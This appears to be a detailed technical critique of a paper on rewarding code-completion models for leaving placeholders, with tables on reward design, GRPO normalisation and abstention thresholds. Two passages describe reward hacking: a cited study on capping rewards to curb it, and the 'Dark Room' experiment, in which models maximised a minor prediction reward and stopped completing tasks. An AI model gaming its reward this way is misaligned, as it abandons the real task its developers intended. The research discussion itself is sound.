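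All these figures assume that the target is the code the developer ended up with. Zhu and colleagues never say so plainly. The target may instead be a version of that code with a placeholder already marked where the value should be. The rewards are then very different:

| Output | Reward if the target is `discount = 0.75` | Reward if the target is `discount = [    ]` |
|---|---|---|
| `discount = [    ]` | 0.53 | 1.00 |
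| `discount = 0.75` | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| `discount = 0.9` | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| `discount = get_rate(user)` | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| `discount = ` (unmarked gap) | 0.56 | 0.96 |

Some of the paper's wording fits a target that is final code. In the theoretical part, y* is the code the developer wants, and the appendix on the reward uses the same symbol. The appendix also describes an output with correctly used placeholders as "a proper subsequence" of the target, in which placeholders replace the uncertain parts, which suggests that the target has real text there.

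Other, stronger evidence indicates that the target in the reward is probably the version with marked placeholders. The count of missing characters explicitly excludes the placeholder symbol, which would be pointless if targets never contained one. Zhu and colleagues built their placeholder examples by taking developers' final code and putting placeholders where an earlier model had guessed wrong, and they used the same data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they measure developers' effort in their evaluation, they use a separate symbol for the code the developer wrote.

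On that reading, training uses both columns of the table: the left when the earlier model had guessed correctly and the target is ordinary code, and the right when it had guessed wrong and the target contains a placeholder. In the right column, the placeholder scores higher than every wrong value, including near misses, but only 0.04 higher than the unmarked gap.

The reward also penalises correct values, because the developer's real value isn't in the target. If the target is `discount = [    ]` and the real value is `0.75`, a model that writes `0.75` earns 0.53, the same as a placeholder earns when the target is `0.75`. The wrong value `0.9` earns more, because it is one character shorter and the reward treats every character of either value as invented. This matters most when the model in training is better than the earlier one and could have filled some of those gaps correctly.

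Suppose the model is unsure whether the target is `discount = 0.75` or `discount = [    ]`. Either output earns 1 if it matches the target and 0.53 if it doesn't, so the better choice is whichever target is more likely. The model therefore also learns to predict where the earlier model went wrong, and the relative effort of filling gaps and fixing errors has little effect on its choice.

### What the weights would change

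The weight α_lazy discourages excessive placeholders. Suppose the target is again the final code, and the model replaces the whole line with one placeholder. The similarity is 0, and the 15 missing characters lower the reward to −0.60. Without the weight, the reward would be 0, well above the −0.09 for `get_rate(user)`, even though the developer would have to type the entire line.

Raising α_lazy lowers the reward for outputs with placeholders and does not change the reward for other outputs. At 2.0, the placeholder on the discount line would earn 0.24 instead of 0.53, and the threshold against `get_rate(user)` on that prompt would fall from 0.57 to 0.31. At 0.5, the placeholder would earn 0.67, slightly more than the output `0.9` would, and the threshold would rise to 0.70.

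With a higher α_lazy, adding an error to an output that contains a placeholder could also raise its reward. The weight multiplies the penalty when the output contains only placeholders and correct text, but it multiplies the character count when there is also an error. Because the penalty function flattens out, doubling the count less than doubles the penalty. At a weight of 2.0, adding a stray semicolon after the placeholder would raise the reward from 0.24 to 0.31, whereas at 1.0 it lowers the reward from 0.53 to 0.45.

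Raising the other weight, α_error, to penalise invented content more heavily would not change the rewards for `0.9` and `get_rate(user)`, because the weight applies only to outputs that also contain a placeholder. It could even encourage guessing. For example, a model might get ten characters of a 60-character target wrong in one place and be unsure of a four-character value in another. If it guesses the value and gets every character wrong, the reward is 0.03. A placeholder receives 0.08 with α_error at 1.0, but only 0.01 with α_error at 2.0, which is less than the reward for the wrong guess, because each character invented in the earlier mistake now counts twice.

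To penalise inventions more than omissions, the designers would have to weight invented characters whether or not the output has a placeholder. With the final code as the target, that weight would have to be nearly 4 for `0.9` to score below the placeholder. No weight would make `0.5` score below it, because `0.5` has no invented characters.

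## What training with the placeholder reward achieved

Zhu and colleagues built their training data from records of developers using an existing completion tool. In 61 per cent of more than 3 million interactions, the developer either edited a suggestion after accepting it, or rejected it and then wrote something at least 80 per cent similar. In these cases, much of the suggestion was therefore right, and the developer's changes showed where it was wrong.

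Suggestions that matched the developer's final code exactly became concrete training examples, and the rest were given placeholders at the tokens where the two versions differed. The researchers removed examples in which placeholders made up more than about a third of the tokens. This left 5,000 concrete examples and 10,000 with placeholders. They used both sets first for supervised fine-tuning and then for GRPO with the APC reward.

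Some of those differences may only reflect the weakness of the earlier tool. Professional annotators therefore checked each placeholder in the test set, though not in the training examples, and removed cases where the context determined the value, leaving 523 test items. On a subset judged by several annotators, agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

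### Results across eleven models

The researchers trained eleven open models from four families, with between 1.5 and 15 billion parameters. In the table below, the placeholder rate is the share of outputs on the 523-item test that contain at least one placeholder. Editing cost is 100 × (1 − edit similarity), where edit similarity compares the output with the code the developer finally wrote. The last column gives edit similarity, out of 100, on ordinary completion, which was tested on 6,848 pieces cut from short, self-contained functions. None of these pieces calls for a placeholder.

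| Model | Placeholder rate, before → after | Cost, untrained | Cost, fine-tuned | Cost, after GRPO | Total fall in cost | Ordinary completion, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 0.2% → 60.2% | 72.9 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 50% | 77.4 → 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 2.5% → 43.6% | 45.4 | 40.6 | 36.6 | 19% | 83.2 → 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.2% → 68.3% | 60.8 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 40% | 54.7 → 86.1 |
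| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0% → 65.2% | 62.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 45% | 57.8 → 79.8 |
| CodeGemma 2B | 0% → 51.6% | 55.9 | 44.1 | 37.1 | 34% | 80.6 → 74.8 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0% → 47.6% | 48.9 | 38.1 | 34.7 | 29% | 77.7 → 75.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% → 61.6% | 68.1 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 45% | 42.8 → 70.5 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0% → 64.1% | 66.0 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 44% | 49.0 → 68.5 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 0% → 59.1% | 67.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 44% | 75.5 → 79.2 |
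| StarCoder2 7B | 0% → 49.3% | 62.8 | 37.3 | 35.4 | 44% | 79.8 → 74.2 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 0% → 67.9% | 69.9 | 38.3 | 35.8 | 49% | 78.4 → 78.7 |

All eleven models learned to leave placeholders, though every item in this test calls for one and even the best model wrote only concrete code on about a third of them. Of the outputs with placeholders, between 34 and 51 per cent matched the reference exactly, in both the text and the position of the gaps. (The paper prints 11.47 per cent for StarCoder2 7B, but its other scores for that model imply 41.47.)

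How far a model's cost fell depends mostly on its cost before training. Costs ranged from 45 to 73 before training and from 34 to 38 after it. Qwen 3B's cost fell least because it was already the lowest before training, and it finished level with models whose cost fell by more than 40 per cent.

Ordinary completion was stable or improved for six models, but edit similarity fell for the other five, by between 2.7 and 6.5 points. The share of exact matches also fell for those five, by less than a point in four cases and by 3.9 points for StarCoder2 7B. Zhu and colleagues' description of the results as "without obvious degradation" is therefore fair only for the first six. Exact matches barely changed for Qwen 1.5B, so most of its loss in edit similarity comes from completions that were wrong anyway. Their average similarity to the target fell from about 61 to 51.

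No model ever left a placeholder in the ordinary test, before or after training. The researchers take this as evidence that the models learned when placeholders are appropriate. But the ordinary test uses self-contained programming exercises and the placeholder test uses code from developers' daily work, so a model could tell them apart by style. A harder test would use code from developers' daily work in which the next value is predictable. The closest evidence comes from live use, where the model left an average of 1.34 placeholders per completion, compared with 1.16 on the placeholder test, where every item needs at least one. Either developers' code contains many unpredictable values or the model leaves some placeholders it doesn't need.

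### How much the reward added

To separate the data from the reward, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B in several ways and measured the editing cost of each version.

| Training | Editing cost | Fall from the previous row | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.75 | | |
| Fine-tuning on developers' final code, without placeholders | 39.29 | 21.46 | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on the placeholder examples instead | 37.73 | 1.56 | 6% |
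| The same, then GRPO with plain edit similarity as the reward | 37.02 | 0.71 | 3% |
| The same, then GRPO with the APC reward instead | 36.38 | 0.64 | 3% |

Nearly nine tenths of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning on data without placeholders. The untrained model's low score was probably due to the format of the task. It scored only 55 on ordinary completion, against 83 for the 3B model in the same family, and the larger model is unlikely to have had less programming knowledge. Fine-tuning on final code alone raised its score to 79.5.

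The fairer baseline for judging placeholders is therefore 39.29, the cost for a model tuned on the same kind of work without them. Against that baseline, the full method reduces the cost by 7 per cent rather than 40. This measure may undervalue placeholders, because edit similarity can score a wrong answer that is close to the correct one higher than a placeholder, as it did on the discount line.

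The APC reward's own contribution is very small. With it, the model matched the reference exactly on 168 of the 523 items, compared with 161 under plain edit similarity. A second training run could plausibly reverse a difference of seven items, and Zhu and colleagues report one model and no margin of error. They call the result "comprehensive superiority" because every measure moved in the same direction.

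The two rewards were unlikely to produce very different models, because the APC penalty counts mismatched characters, which already lower edit similarity. On the discount line, where the target is `0.75`, both rewards rank all the outputs in the same order. Under GRPO, rewards that usually rank outputs the same way will usually push the model in similar directions.

In eight of the eleven models, fine-tuning accounts for more than 90 per cent of the fall in cost. The exceptions are Qwen 3B and the two CodeGemma models. After fine-tuning, Qwen 3B and CodeGemma 2B used placeholders in only 13 per cent of test outputs. GRPO raised this to 44 per cent for Qwen 3B and 52 per cent for CodeGemma 2B. Reinforcement learning may therefore be most useful when a model still rarely uses placeholders after fine-tuning. The researchers tried plain edit similarity only on Qwen 7B, so the results don't show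 whether the APC penalty mattered for the other models.

They also ran the ordinary completions from Qwen 7B as code. The share that passed their tests at the first attempt, called pass@1, rose at both stages:

| | Untrained | Fine-tuned | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line completions | 58.0% | 66.2% | 83.2% |
| Multi-line completions | 37.5% | 43.7% | 59.6% |

Here, unlike in editing cost, most of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues credit their reward, which they say trains the model to abstain when uncertain and to be rigorous otherwise. But the model never abstained on these problems, and they give no pass@1 score for a model trained with plain edit similarity as the reward. Reinforcement learning can produce gains of this size without placeholders. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from a team at Microsoft,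 reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on a similar test from 79.6 to 92.0 per cent for single lines and from 53.9 to 75.9 per cent for multiple lines. The reward there came mainly from another language model's judgement of each edit.

### The live comparison

The strongest evidence that placeholders help developers comes from an online test with 1.8 million interactions. Of these, 1.2 million were with a model that wrote only concrete code and 0.6 million were with the APC model.

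| Average per completion | Concrete code only | APC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor moves (keystrokes and edits) | 4.89 | 3.06 | −37% |
| Time to read and edit | 3.28 s | 2.26 s | −31% |
| Length in tokens | 11.05 | 12.53 | +1.48 |

These are large differences in real work, and they don't depend on edit similarity. Zhu and colleagues also cite the longer output as a sign that the savings did not come from suggesting less. However, placeholders account for 1.34 of the extra 1.48 tokens. The amount of concrete code was almost the same in the two groups, at about 11 tokens, which still supports their point.

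The percentages are harder to assess because the paper does not explain how the researchers assigned users to the two groups, how long the test ran or whether the two models had otherwise had the same training. It also gives no margins of error. The Microsoft team, by contrast, assigned users at random, ran its tests for at least five days, averaged the results for each user and reported 95 per cent intervals. Averaging by user helps prevent a few heavy users from dominating the results. In one of that team's tests, dismissed suggestions rose by 16 per cent, plus or minus 19, so the true change could have been zero.

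The results also don't include how often developers accepted the suggestions or how much of the code they kept. Less time per completion is good if developers finish sooner, but it could also mean they reject more suggestions at a glance. These measures can move in opposite directions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports a live test of a filter that hid weak suggestions. Developers accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, but the tool completed a smaller share of their code.

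Caution in general seems to help in live use. The Microsoft team found that its models did better online when the training data was lenient towards making no suggestion in ambiguous cases. But this finding is about withholding a whole edit, so it doesn't show how useful it is to leave a gap inside one.

### Why the averages do not give the cost ratio

Zhu and colleagues also use the live test to estimate C_PC/C_HC, the effort a placeholder takes relative to an error. They divide the APC group's averages by the other group's, which gives 0.69 for time and 0.63 for cursor moves, and round these down to a range of 0.62 to 0.68. Since the ratio is below 1, they conclude that it is now "a statistically proven fact" that placeholders take less effort than errors, as they had assumed.

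But each average covers whole completions, including ones that were entirely right. Suppose that a concrete completion contains e₀ errors on average, that an APC completion contains e₁ errors and n placeholders, and that reading either kind takes effort r. The ratio of the averages is then

$$\frac{r + e_1 C_{HC} + n\,C_{PC}}{r + e_0 C_{HC}}$$

This reduces to C_PC/C_HC if reading takes no effort, the APC model makes no errors and each error in one group matches exactly one placeholder in the other. None of these conditions is likely to hold. One placeholder can replace several errors, or a value the other model would have guessed correctly.

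The paper gives n as 1.34 but doesn't report the number of errors in either group. The table below assumes that reading needs no cursor moves and that the APC model still makes 0.2 errors per completion. It shows what the average number of cursor moves would then imply under three invented values of e₀.

| Errors per concrete completion | Moves per error | Moves per placeholder | C_PC/C_HC | Guessing threshold |
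|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.89 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.92 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.04 | 1.25 | a placeholder never pays |

All three rows produce exactly the averages in the live test. In the last row, a placeholder takes more work to fix than an error, yet the APC group still saves effort because it has fewer places to fix. The live test therefore can't establish that placeholders take less work to fix than errors, and the threshold of 0.35 used earlier is only an illustration. To measure the ratio, the researchers would need to time how long developers take to fill each placeholder and to find and correct each wrong value in similar code.

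### Fixed cut-offs on uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues tested whether replacing uncertain tokens with placeholders would be enough without further training. Using the untrained Qwen models, they replaced tokens whose entropy was above a cut-off or, in a separate run, tokens whose probability was below a cut-off, and repeated this for a range of cut-offs. As the cut-offs became looser and fewer tokens were replaced, the editing cost fell at first and then settled close to that of the unaltered output, as it had to, because a loose enough cut-off replaces nothing. They found no net benefit at any setting, because misplaced placeholders cancelled out the gains from good ones.

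They conclude that the right threshold varies with the context and that a model has to learn it. A simpler explanation is that token probabilities are a poor guide to errors. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) tested how well these probabilities predict which tokens need changing. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a token that should stay had a higher probability than one that needed changing only 52 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states reached 79 per cent. Even a well-chosen threshold on such a weak signal would put many placeholders in the wrong places.

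An earlier experiment with people suggests the same conclusion. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers flawed completions to repair, with up to ten minutes per task. The programmers took an average of 9.28 minutes with no highlighting and 9.58 minutes when the tool highlighted low-probability tokens, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had tended to change reduced the average to 8.61 minutes. Many low-probability tokens are harmless, such as a new variable's name, and the programmers left 74 per cent of the highlighted ones unchanged.

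Token probabilities still have some use. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy was higher on average where their annotators had approved placeholders than in the surrounding code. In *R-U-SURE?*, Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023) marked uncertain code without removing it, and scored the results by an estimate of the editing work saved. On a scale where marking nothing scored 0, fixed cut-offs on token probability scored between 51 and 67. Marking as much as possible scored 82, and their own method, which looks for differences between 31 sampled completions, scored 84. A mistaken mark does less harm than a mistaken placeholder, because the correct code is still there.

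The metric also puts cut-offs at a disadvantage in the Tencent test, because removing a wrong token of one or two characters hardly improves edit similarity, whereas removing a correct word lowers it noticeably. The researchers also applied the cut-offs to models that had not had even ordinary fine-tuning, so they started from a worse position than the trained models. A fairer test would apply them to the Qwen 7B model tuned on developers' final code and measure how much they narrow the gap between its cost of 39.29 and the full method's 36.38.

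## Limiting extreme negative rewards

The APC reward counts mismatched characters, and a bad output can have hundreds of them. The first few lower the reward by nearly 0.1 each. If every later mismatch had the same effect, an output with 200 mismatches would be penalised by about 20, while a perfect completion earns 1. The penalty function prevents this by flattening as mismatches increase, and Zhu and colleagues add the floor of −1 to avoid "catastrophic negative signals" early in training.

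Such limits can also change what the model learns, because a penalty that stops growing may be too small to discourage a bad guess.

### One extreme reward in a group

Suppose four outputs for one prompt receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and −20. The mean is −4.53 and the standard deviation is 8.94. The table compares the outputs' advantages with those in a group where the worst reward is −1.

| Output | Reward, no limit | Advantage | Reward, limited to −1 | Advantage |
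|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Good placeholder | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Needless placeholder | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Long invention | −20 | −1.73 | −1 | −1.65 |

With the reward of −20, training reinforces the other three outputs almost equally. The exact match's advantage is only 0.06 higher than the good placeholder's, compared with 0.67 higher when the worst reward is −1. The extreme penalty discourages the invention only slightly more, lowering its advantage from −1.65 to −1.73.

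*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in any group. As one reward in a group of G falls without limit, its advantage approaches −√(G − 1), and every other advantage approaches 1/√(G − 1). For four outputs, these limits are −1.73 and 0.58.

They also moved one reward by 16 standard deviations in 5,000 stored groups of 16 outputs. The differences among the other outputs' advantages shrank to 3.5 per cent of their original size. Their remedy measures each reward's distance u from a centre that one outlier barely moves, then replaces u with u/√(1 + (u/κ)²). This hardly changes small distances and keeps the result from exceeding κ. It preserved 52 per cent of the differences.

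The benefit in training was much smaller. Used alone, this change to the rewards raised accuracy by an average of one percentage point across five mathematics tests, with no gain on two of them. Extreme rewards clearly distort advantages, but the evidence that they harm the finished model is weaker.

GRPO can also run without dividing by the standard deviation. The exact match's advantage would then stay 0.5 above the good placeholder's, but the four advantages would be 5.53, 5.03, 4.93 and −15.48, so this prompt would change the model far more than a prompt whose rewards all lie between −1 and 1.

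### How the APC penalty flattens

The penalty function simplifies to

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{x + 10}$$

The penalty reaches nine tenths of its maximum at 90 mismatched characters. Its slope is 10/(x + 10)², where x is the number of mismatched characters, so each extra character adds about 0.1 at the start, 0.025 at 10 characters and 0.001 at 90.

This shape has some support from other work. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends rewards that rise quickly and then level off, and reports that capping rewards reduced reward hacking. That experiment capped high rewards rather than penalties, so it only indirectly supports limiting penalties. Flattening the penalty also makes sense for invented text, because a developer can delete a hundred wrong characters at once. It makes less sense for missing text, which the developer has to type character by character.

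Flattening also affects the choice between a placeholder and a guess. Suppose the target is the developer's final code and the model is unsure of a value n characters long. A placeholder leaves n characters missing, for a penalty of f(n). A wrong guess of the same length with no matching characters has a penalty of f(2n). The difference is

$$f(2n) - f(n) = \frac{5n}{(n+5)(n+10)}$$

This is largest when n is √50, or about 7. The last column below adds the effect of edit similarity when 11 correct characters come before the value, as in the discount line.

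| Length of the value | Penalty for a placeholder | Penalty for a wrong guess | Extra penalty for guessing | Total difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The reward advantage of a placeholder over an invented value is therefore largest when the value is about 7 to 20 characters long. Most of that advantage is gone at 100 characters, even though a long invention probably takes more effort to read and reject than a short one.

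The likelier reading of the paper is that the target already contains a placeholder when an earlier model guessed wrong. In that case the preference doesn't fade, because a placeholder matches the target exactly and has no penalty. A wrong guess has a penalty of f(n), which rises from 0.41 at 7 characters to 0.91 at 100.

On either reading, one long error can leave little extra penalty for another. Suppose the target is the final code and an output already has 90 mismatched characters. If the model is also unsure of a four-character value, a wrong guess adds only 0.004 more to the penalty than a placeholder does, compared with 0.16 in an otherwise correct output. However, the completions are usually too short to have that many errors.

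### A floor that the reward never reaches

With the published weights, the floor of −1 has no effect. Edit similarity is never below 0 and f is always below 1, so the reward is always above −1. An output with 500 mismatched characters and nothing in common with the target receives a reward of −0.98.

A larger α_error wouldn't change this, because it is applied inside f. The floor could take effect only if α_lazy were above 1 and an output had placeholders but no invented content. With α_lazy at 2.0, replacing the whole 15-character discount line with a placeholder would give a reward of −1.2, which the floor would raise to −1.

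*Typhoon OCR 2* (Nonesung, Nitarach et al., 2026) limits the penalty for structural faults with a floor that outputs can reach. The system transcribes images of documents, and its reward is an accuracy score multiplied by 1 − 0.1k, where k is the number of kinds of structural fault in the output, such as malformed tables and heavy repetition. The multiplier can't fall below 0.6, the value for four kinds of fault, so a fifth kind lowers the reward only if it also lowers the accuracy score. The floor doesn't apply to outputs that hit the length limit before finishing, which get a reward of 0 however much of the page they transcribed correctly.

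### Small differences can still have large effects

Limiting rewards does not limit advantages in the same way, because group normalisation magnifies small differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first group's quality gaps are ten times larger, but both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

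Normalisation can therefore undo most of the flattening in the APC penalty. Suppose four outputs have 90, 100, 110 and 120 mismatched characters. Ignoring edit similarity, their penalties are nearly equal, between 0.90 and 0.92, but their advantages are 1.42, 0.36, −0.52 and −1.26. A penalty of 0.1 per mismatched character would give almost the same advantages (1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34). The flattening matters mainly when a group contains both good outputs and very bad ones.

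*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly this stretching can go wrong. In one experiment, models played a text-based household game that gave them 10 points for completing the task and up to 0.1 points over a whole game for predicting what they would observe next. The models learned to predict almost perfectly but almost never completed the task, even though the prediction reward was at most a hundredth of the reward for completing it.

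When every attempt at a task failed, the prediction reward was one of the few things that still differed within the group, and normalisation scaled that difference up to full size even when the reward's weight was small. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, and the final success rate was at most 1 per cent in all three runs. Removing the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of models trained without the prediction reward.

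### Saturating, clipping and rescaling

For a three-valued reward, limiting the penalty can also move the guessing threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −9, which sets the threshold at 0.9. Saturating shrinks the −9 by passing it through a function such as f, clipping by cutting it off at a fixed value, and rescaling by multiplying all three rewards by the same number.

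| Method | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Guessing threshold | Average reward of a guess that is 70% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.90 | −2.00 |
| Saturating with f | 1 | 0 | −0.47 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Clipping at −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rescaling by 1/10 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

Saturation and clipping both make the 70 per cent guess worthwhile, although the designer chose the penalty of 9 to prevent such guesses. If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, no penalty of 1 or less can put the threshold above 0.5. Clipping also removes the difference between a penalty of 9 and one of 99. Saturation keeps the penalty of 99 larger, but both thresholds are still below 0.5.

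The function Li and colleagues use has a similar effect. If κ is 1 and the group's centre equals the reward for abstaining, the rewards become 0.71, 0 and −0.99, and the threshold falls to 0.58.

Researchers faced this problem when they trained programs to play Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same training settings would work for games with very different scores. The researchers acknowledged that the program could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

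van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points. After clipping, it counts the same as a single point in Pong, so the program learns to collect rewards often instead of maximising its score. They removed the clipping and rescaled the program's learning targets by a running estimate of their size, with no loss of overall performance.

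Rescaling leaves the threshold unchanged but shrinks the reward for a correct answer, from 1 to 0.1 in the table. This makes no difference when every prompt has the same penalty, but when the penalty varies between prompts, the scaling factor determines how much each prompt influences the model.

### Why an earlier attempt ignored the stated threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to follow the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. In their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each training question, stated it in the prompt and penalised wrong answers by t/(1 − t).

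After training with GRPO, the model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt set, even at 0, when any guess was worth making. Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds had made the training signal too noisy, and instead trained models to report their confidence.

He and colleagues found a more specific cause in group normalisation. Suppose a group contains only two reward values, a higher one r_H and a lower one r_L, and a fraction ρ of the outputs earn the higher one. The mean and standard deviation are

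$$\bar{r} = \rho\,r_H + (1-\rho)\,r_L, \qquad \sigma = (r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

The higher reward is (1 − ρ)(r_H − r_L) above the mean, and the lower one is ρ(r_H − r_L) below it. Dividing by σ cancels the gap r_H − r_L, which leaves

$$A_H = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_L = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The advantages depend only on how many outputs earned each reward. In a group with six abstentions and two wrong answers, a wrong answer gets −1.73 whether its penalty is 0.11 or 9. The stated threshold makes a difference only if the group also contains a correct answer:

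| Group of eight outputs | Output | Advantage, t = 0.1 | Advantage, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 abstentions, 2 wrong | Abstention | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| | Wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 2 correct, 4 abstentions, 2 wrong | Correct | 1.72 | 0.74 |
| | Abstention | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| | Wrong | −0.74 | −1.72 |

In the mixed group, a higher threshold makes the advantage of abstaining positive instead of negative, as it should. But He and colleagues found that mixed groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. Most groups had only one or two reward values.

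The loss of information is clearest in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalisation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. If one output is a guess and the other an abstention, the guess gets an advantage of 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. On average, training therefore favours the guess if it is right more than half the time, whatever penalty the designer chose.

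When He and colleagues repeated ERT with 16 outputs per question instead of 8, the model still largely ignored the stated threshold. Larger groups contain more varied outputs, and on mathematics questions more groups kept all three reward values, so a modest number of informative groups does not seem to be enough.

The problem is probably less severe for the APC reward, which differs for almost every output. But if a group contains only one placeholder version and one wrong version of a line, changing the weights changes the advantages only if it reverses the order of the two rewards.

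### Rescaling without losing the threshold

He and colleagues' own method, Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC), subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty produces advantages of larger magnitude. This makes the penalty t/(1 − t) a problem again, because questions with high thresholds can dominate training.

Their solution is to multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b determines how strongly to shrink the rewards at high thresholds:

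| Output | Reward | t = 0.9, b = 0 | t = 0.9, b = 0.5 | t = 0.9, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1 − t)^b | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | −t(1 − t)^(b−1) | −9 | −2.85 | −0.9 |

All three rewards shrink by the same factor, so the guessing threshold stays at t for any b. If b is below 1, the penalty still grows without limit as t approaches 1. At b = 1, the penalty equals t, so it never exceeds 1.

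Wu and colleagues had also described a version with limited rewards, though not for ERT. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Doubling the rewards for b = 1 and then adding 2t − 1 gives the same values. Subtracting the group mean removes the added amount, so without normalisation this version would give advantages exactly twice those for b = 1.

The value of b determines how much more a high threshold counts than a low one. The next table shows the advantage of a wrong answer in the earlier group of six abstentions and two wrong answers.

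| Calculation | t = 0.1 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| With division by the standard deviation | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Without division, b = 0 | −0.083 | −6.75 |
| Without division, b = 0.5 | −0.079 | −2.13 |
| Without division, b = 1 | −0.075 | −0.68 |

A wrong answer under the higher threshold counts 81 times as much as one under the lower threshold at b = 0, and 9 times as much at b = 1. He and colleagues start training at b = 0 and raise b steadily to 1 by the last step. They reason that large penalties help the model learn the difference between thresholds early on, and that smaller ones keep later training stable.

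### Results of RLEC

He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems and half were factual questions with supporting paragraphs, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. The stated threshold ranged from 0 to 0.9.

As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. Models trained with ERT, with a fixed penalty of 1 or with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward hardly changed.

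It can also respond to small changes in the threshold. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the researchers raised the threshold in steps of 0.01. Abstention rose fairly smoothly, even between 0.90 and 0.95, a range not covered in training. At lower thresholds, the model abstained on many problems it would have answered wrongly and almost none it would have answered correctly.

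The model still answers too readily at high thresholds. Its accuracy of 81 per cent is well short of the 90 per cent threshold set in the prompt, and the gap is much wider on obscure facts. On the SimpleQA-Verified test, the model is right only about 5 per cent of the time when it has to answer. Its accuracy on that test fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. It abstained more often, which halved its losses under a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

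A model with 30 billion parameters did somewhat better, with an average shortfall of 8 points over the eight benchmarks, compared with 11 for the smaller model. Its shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified was still 37 points.

### How much the limit on the penalty helped

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained other versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. When they restored division by the standard deviation, the model again ignored the threshold. This is good evidence for their explanation of why ERT failed.

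The case for limiting the penalty is weaker. In the table below, the shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions falls below the stated threshold t, averaged over thresholds and benchmarks. The score is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so higher is better.

| Training | Does abstention follow the threshold? | Accuracy when the model must answer | Shortfall | Score |
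|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 47.1% | 0.151 | 0.072 |
| b = 0 throughout | Yes, but with sharp swings during training | 45.7% | 0.096 | 0.161 |
| b = 0.5 throughout | Yes, but only late in training | 45.8% | 0.094 | 0.165 |
| b = 1 throughout | Hardly | 46.6% | 0.109 | 0.136 |
| b rising from 0 to 1 | Yes | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |

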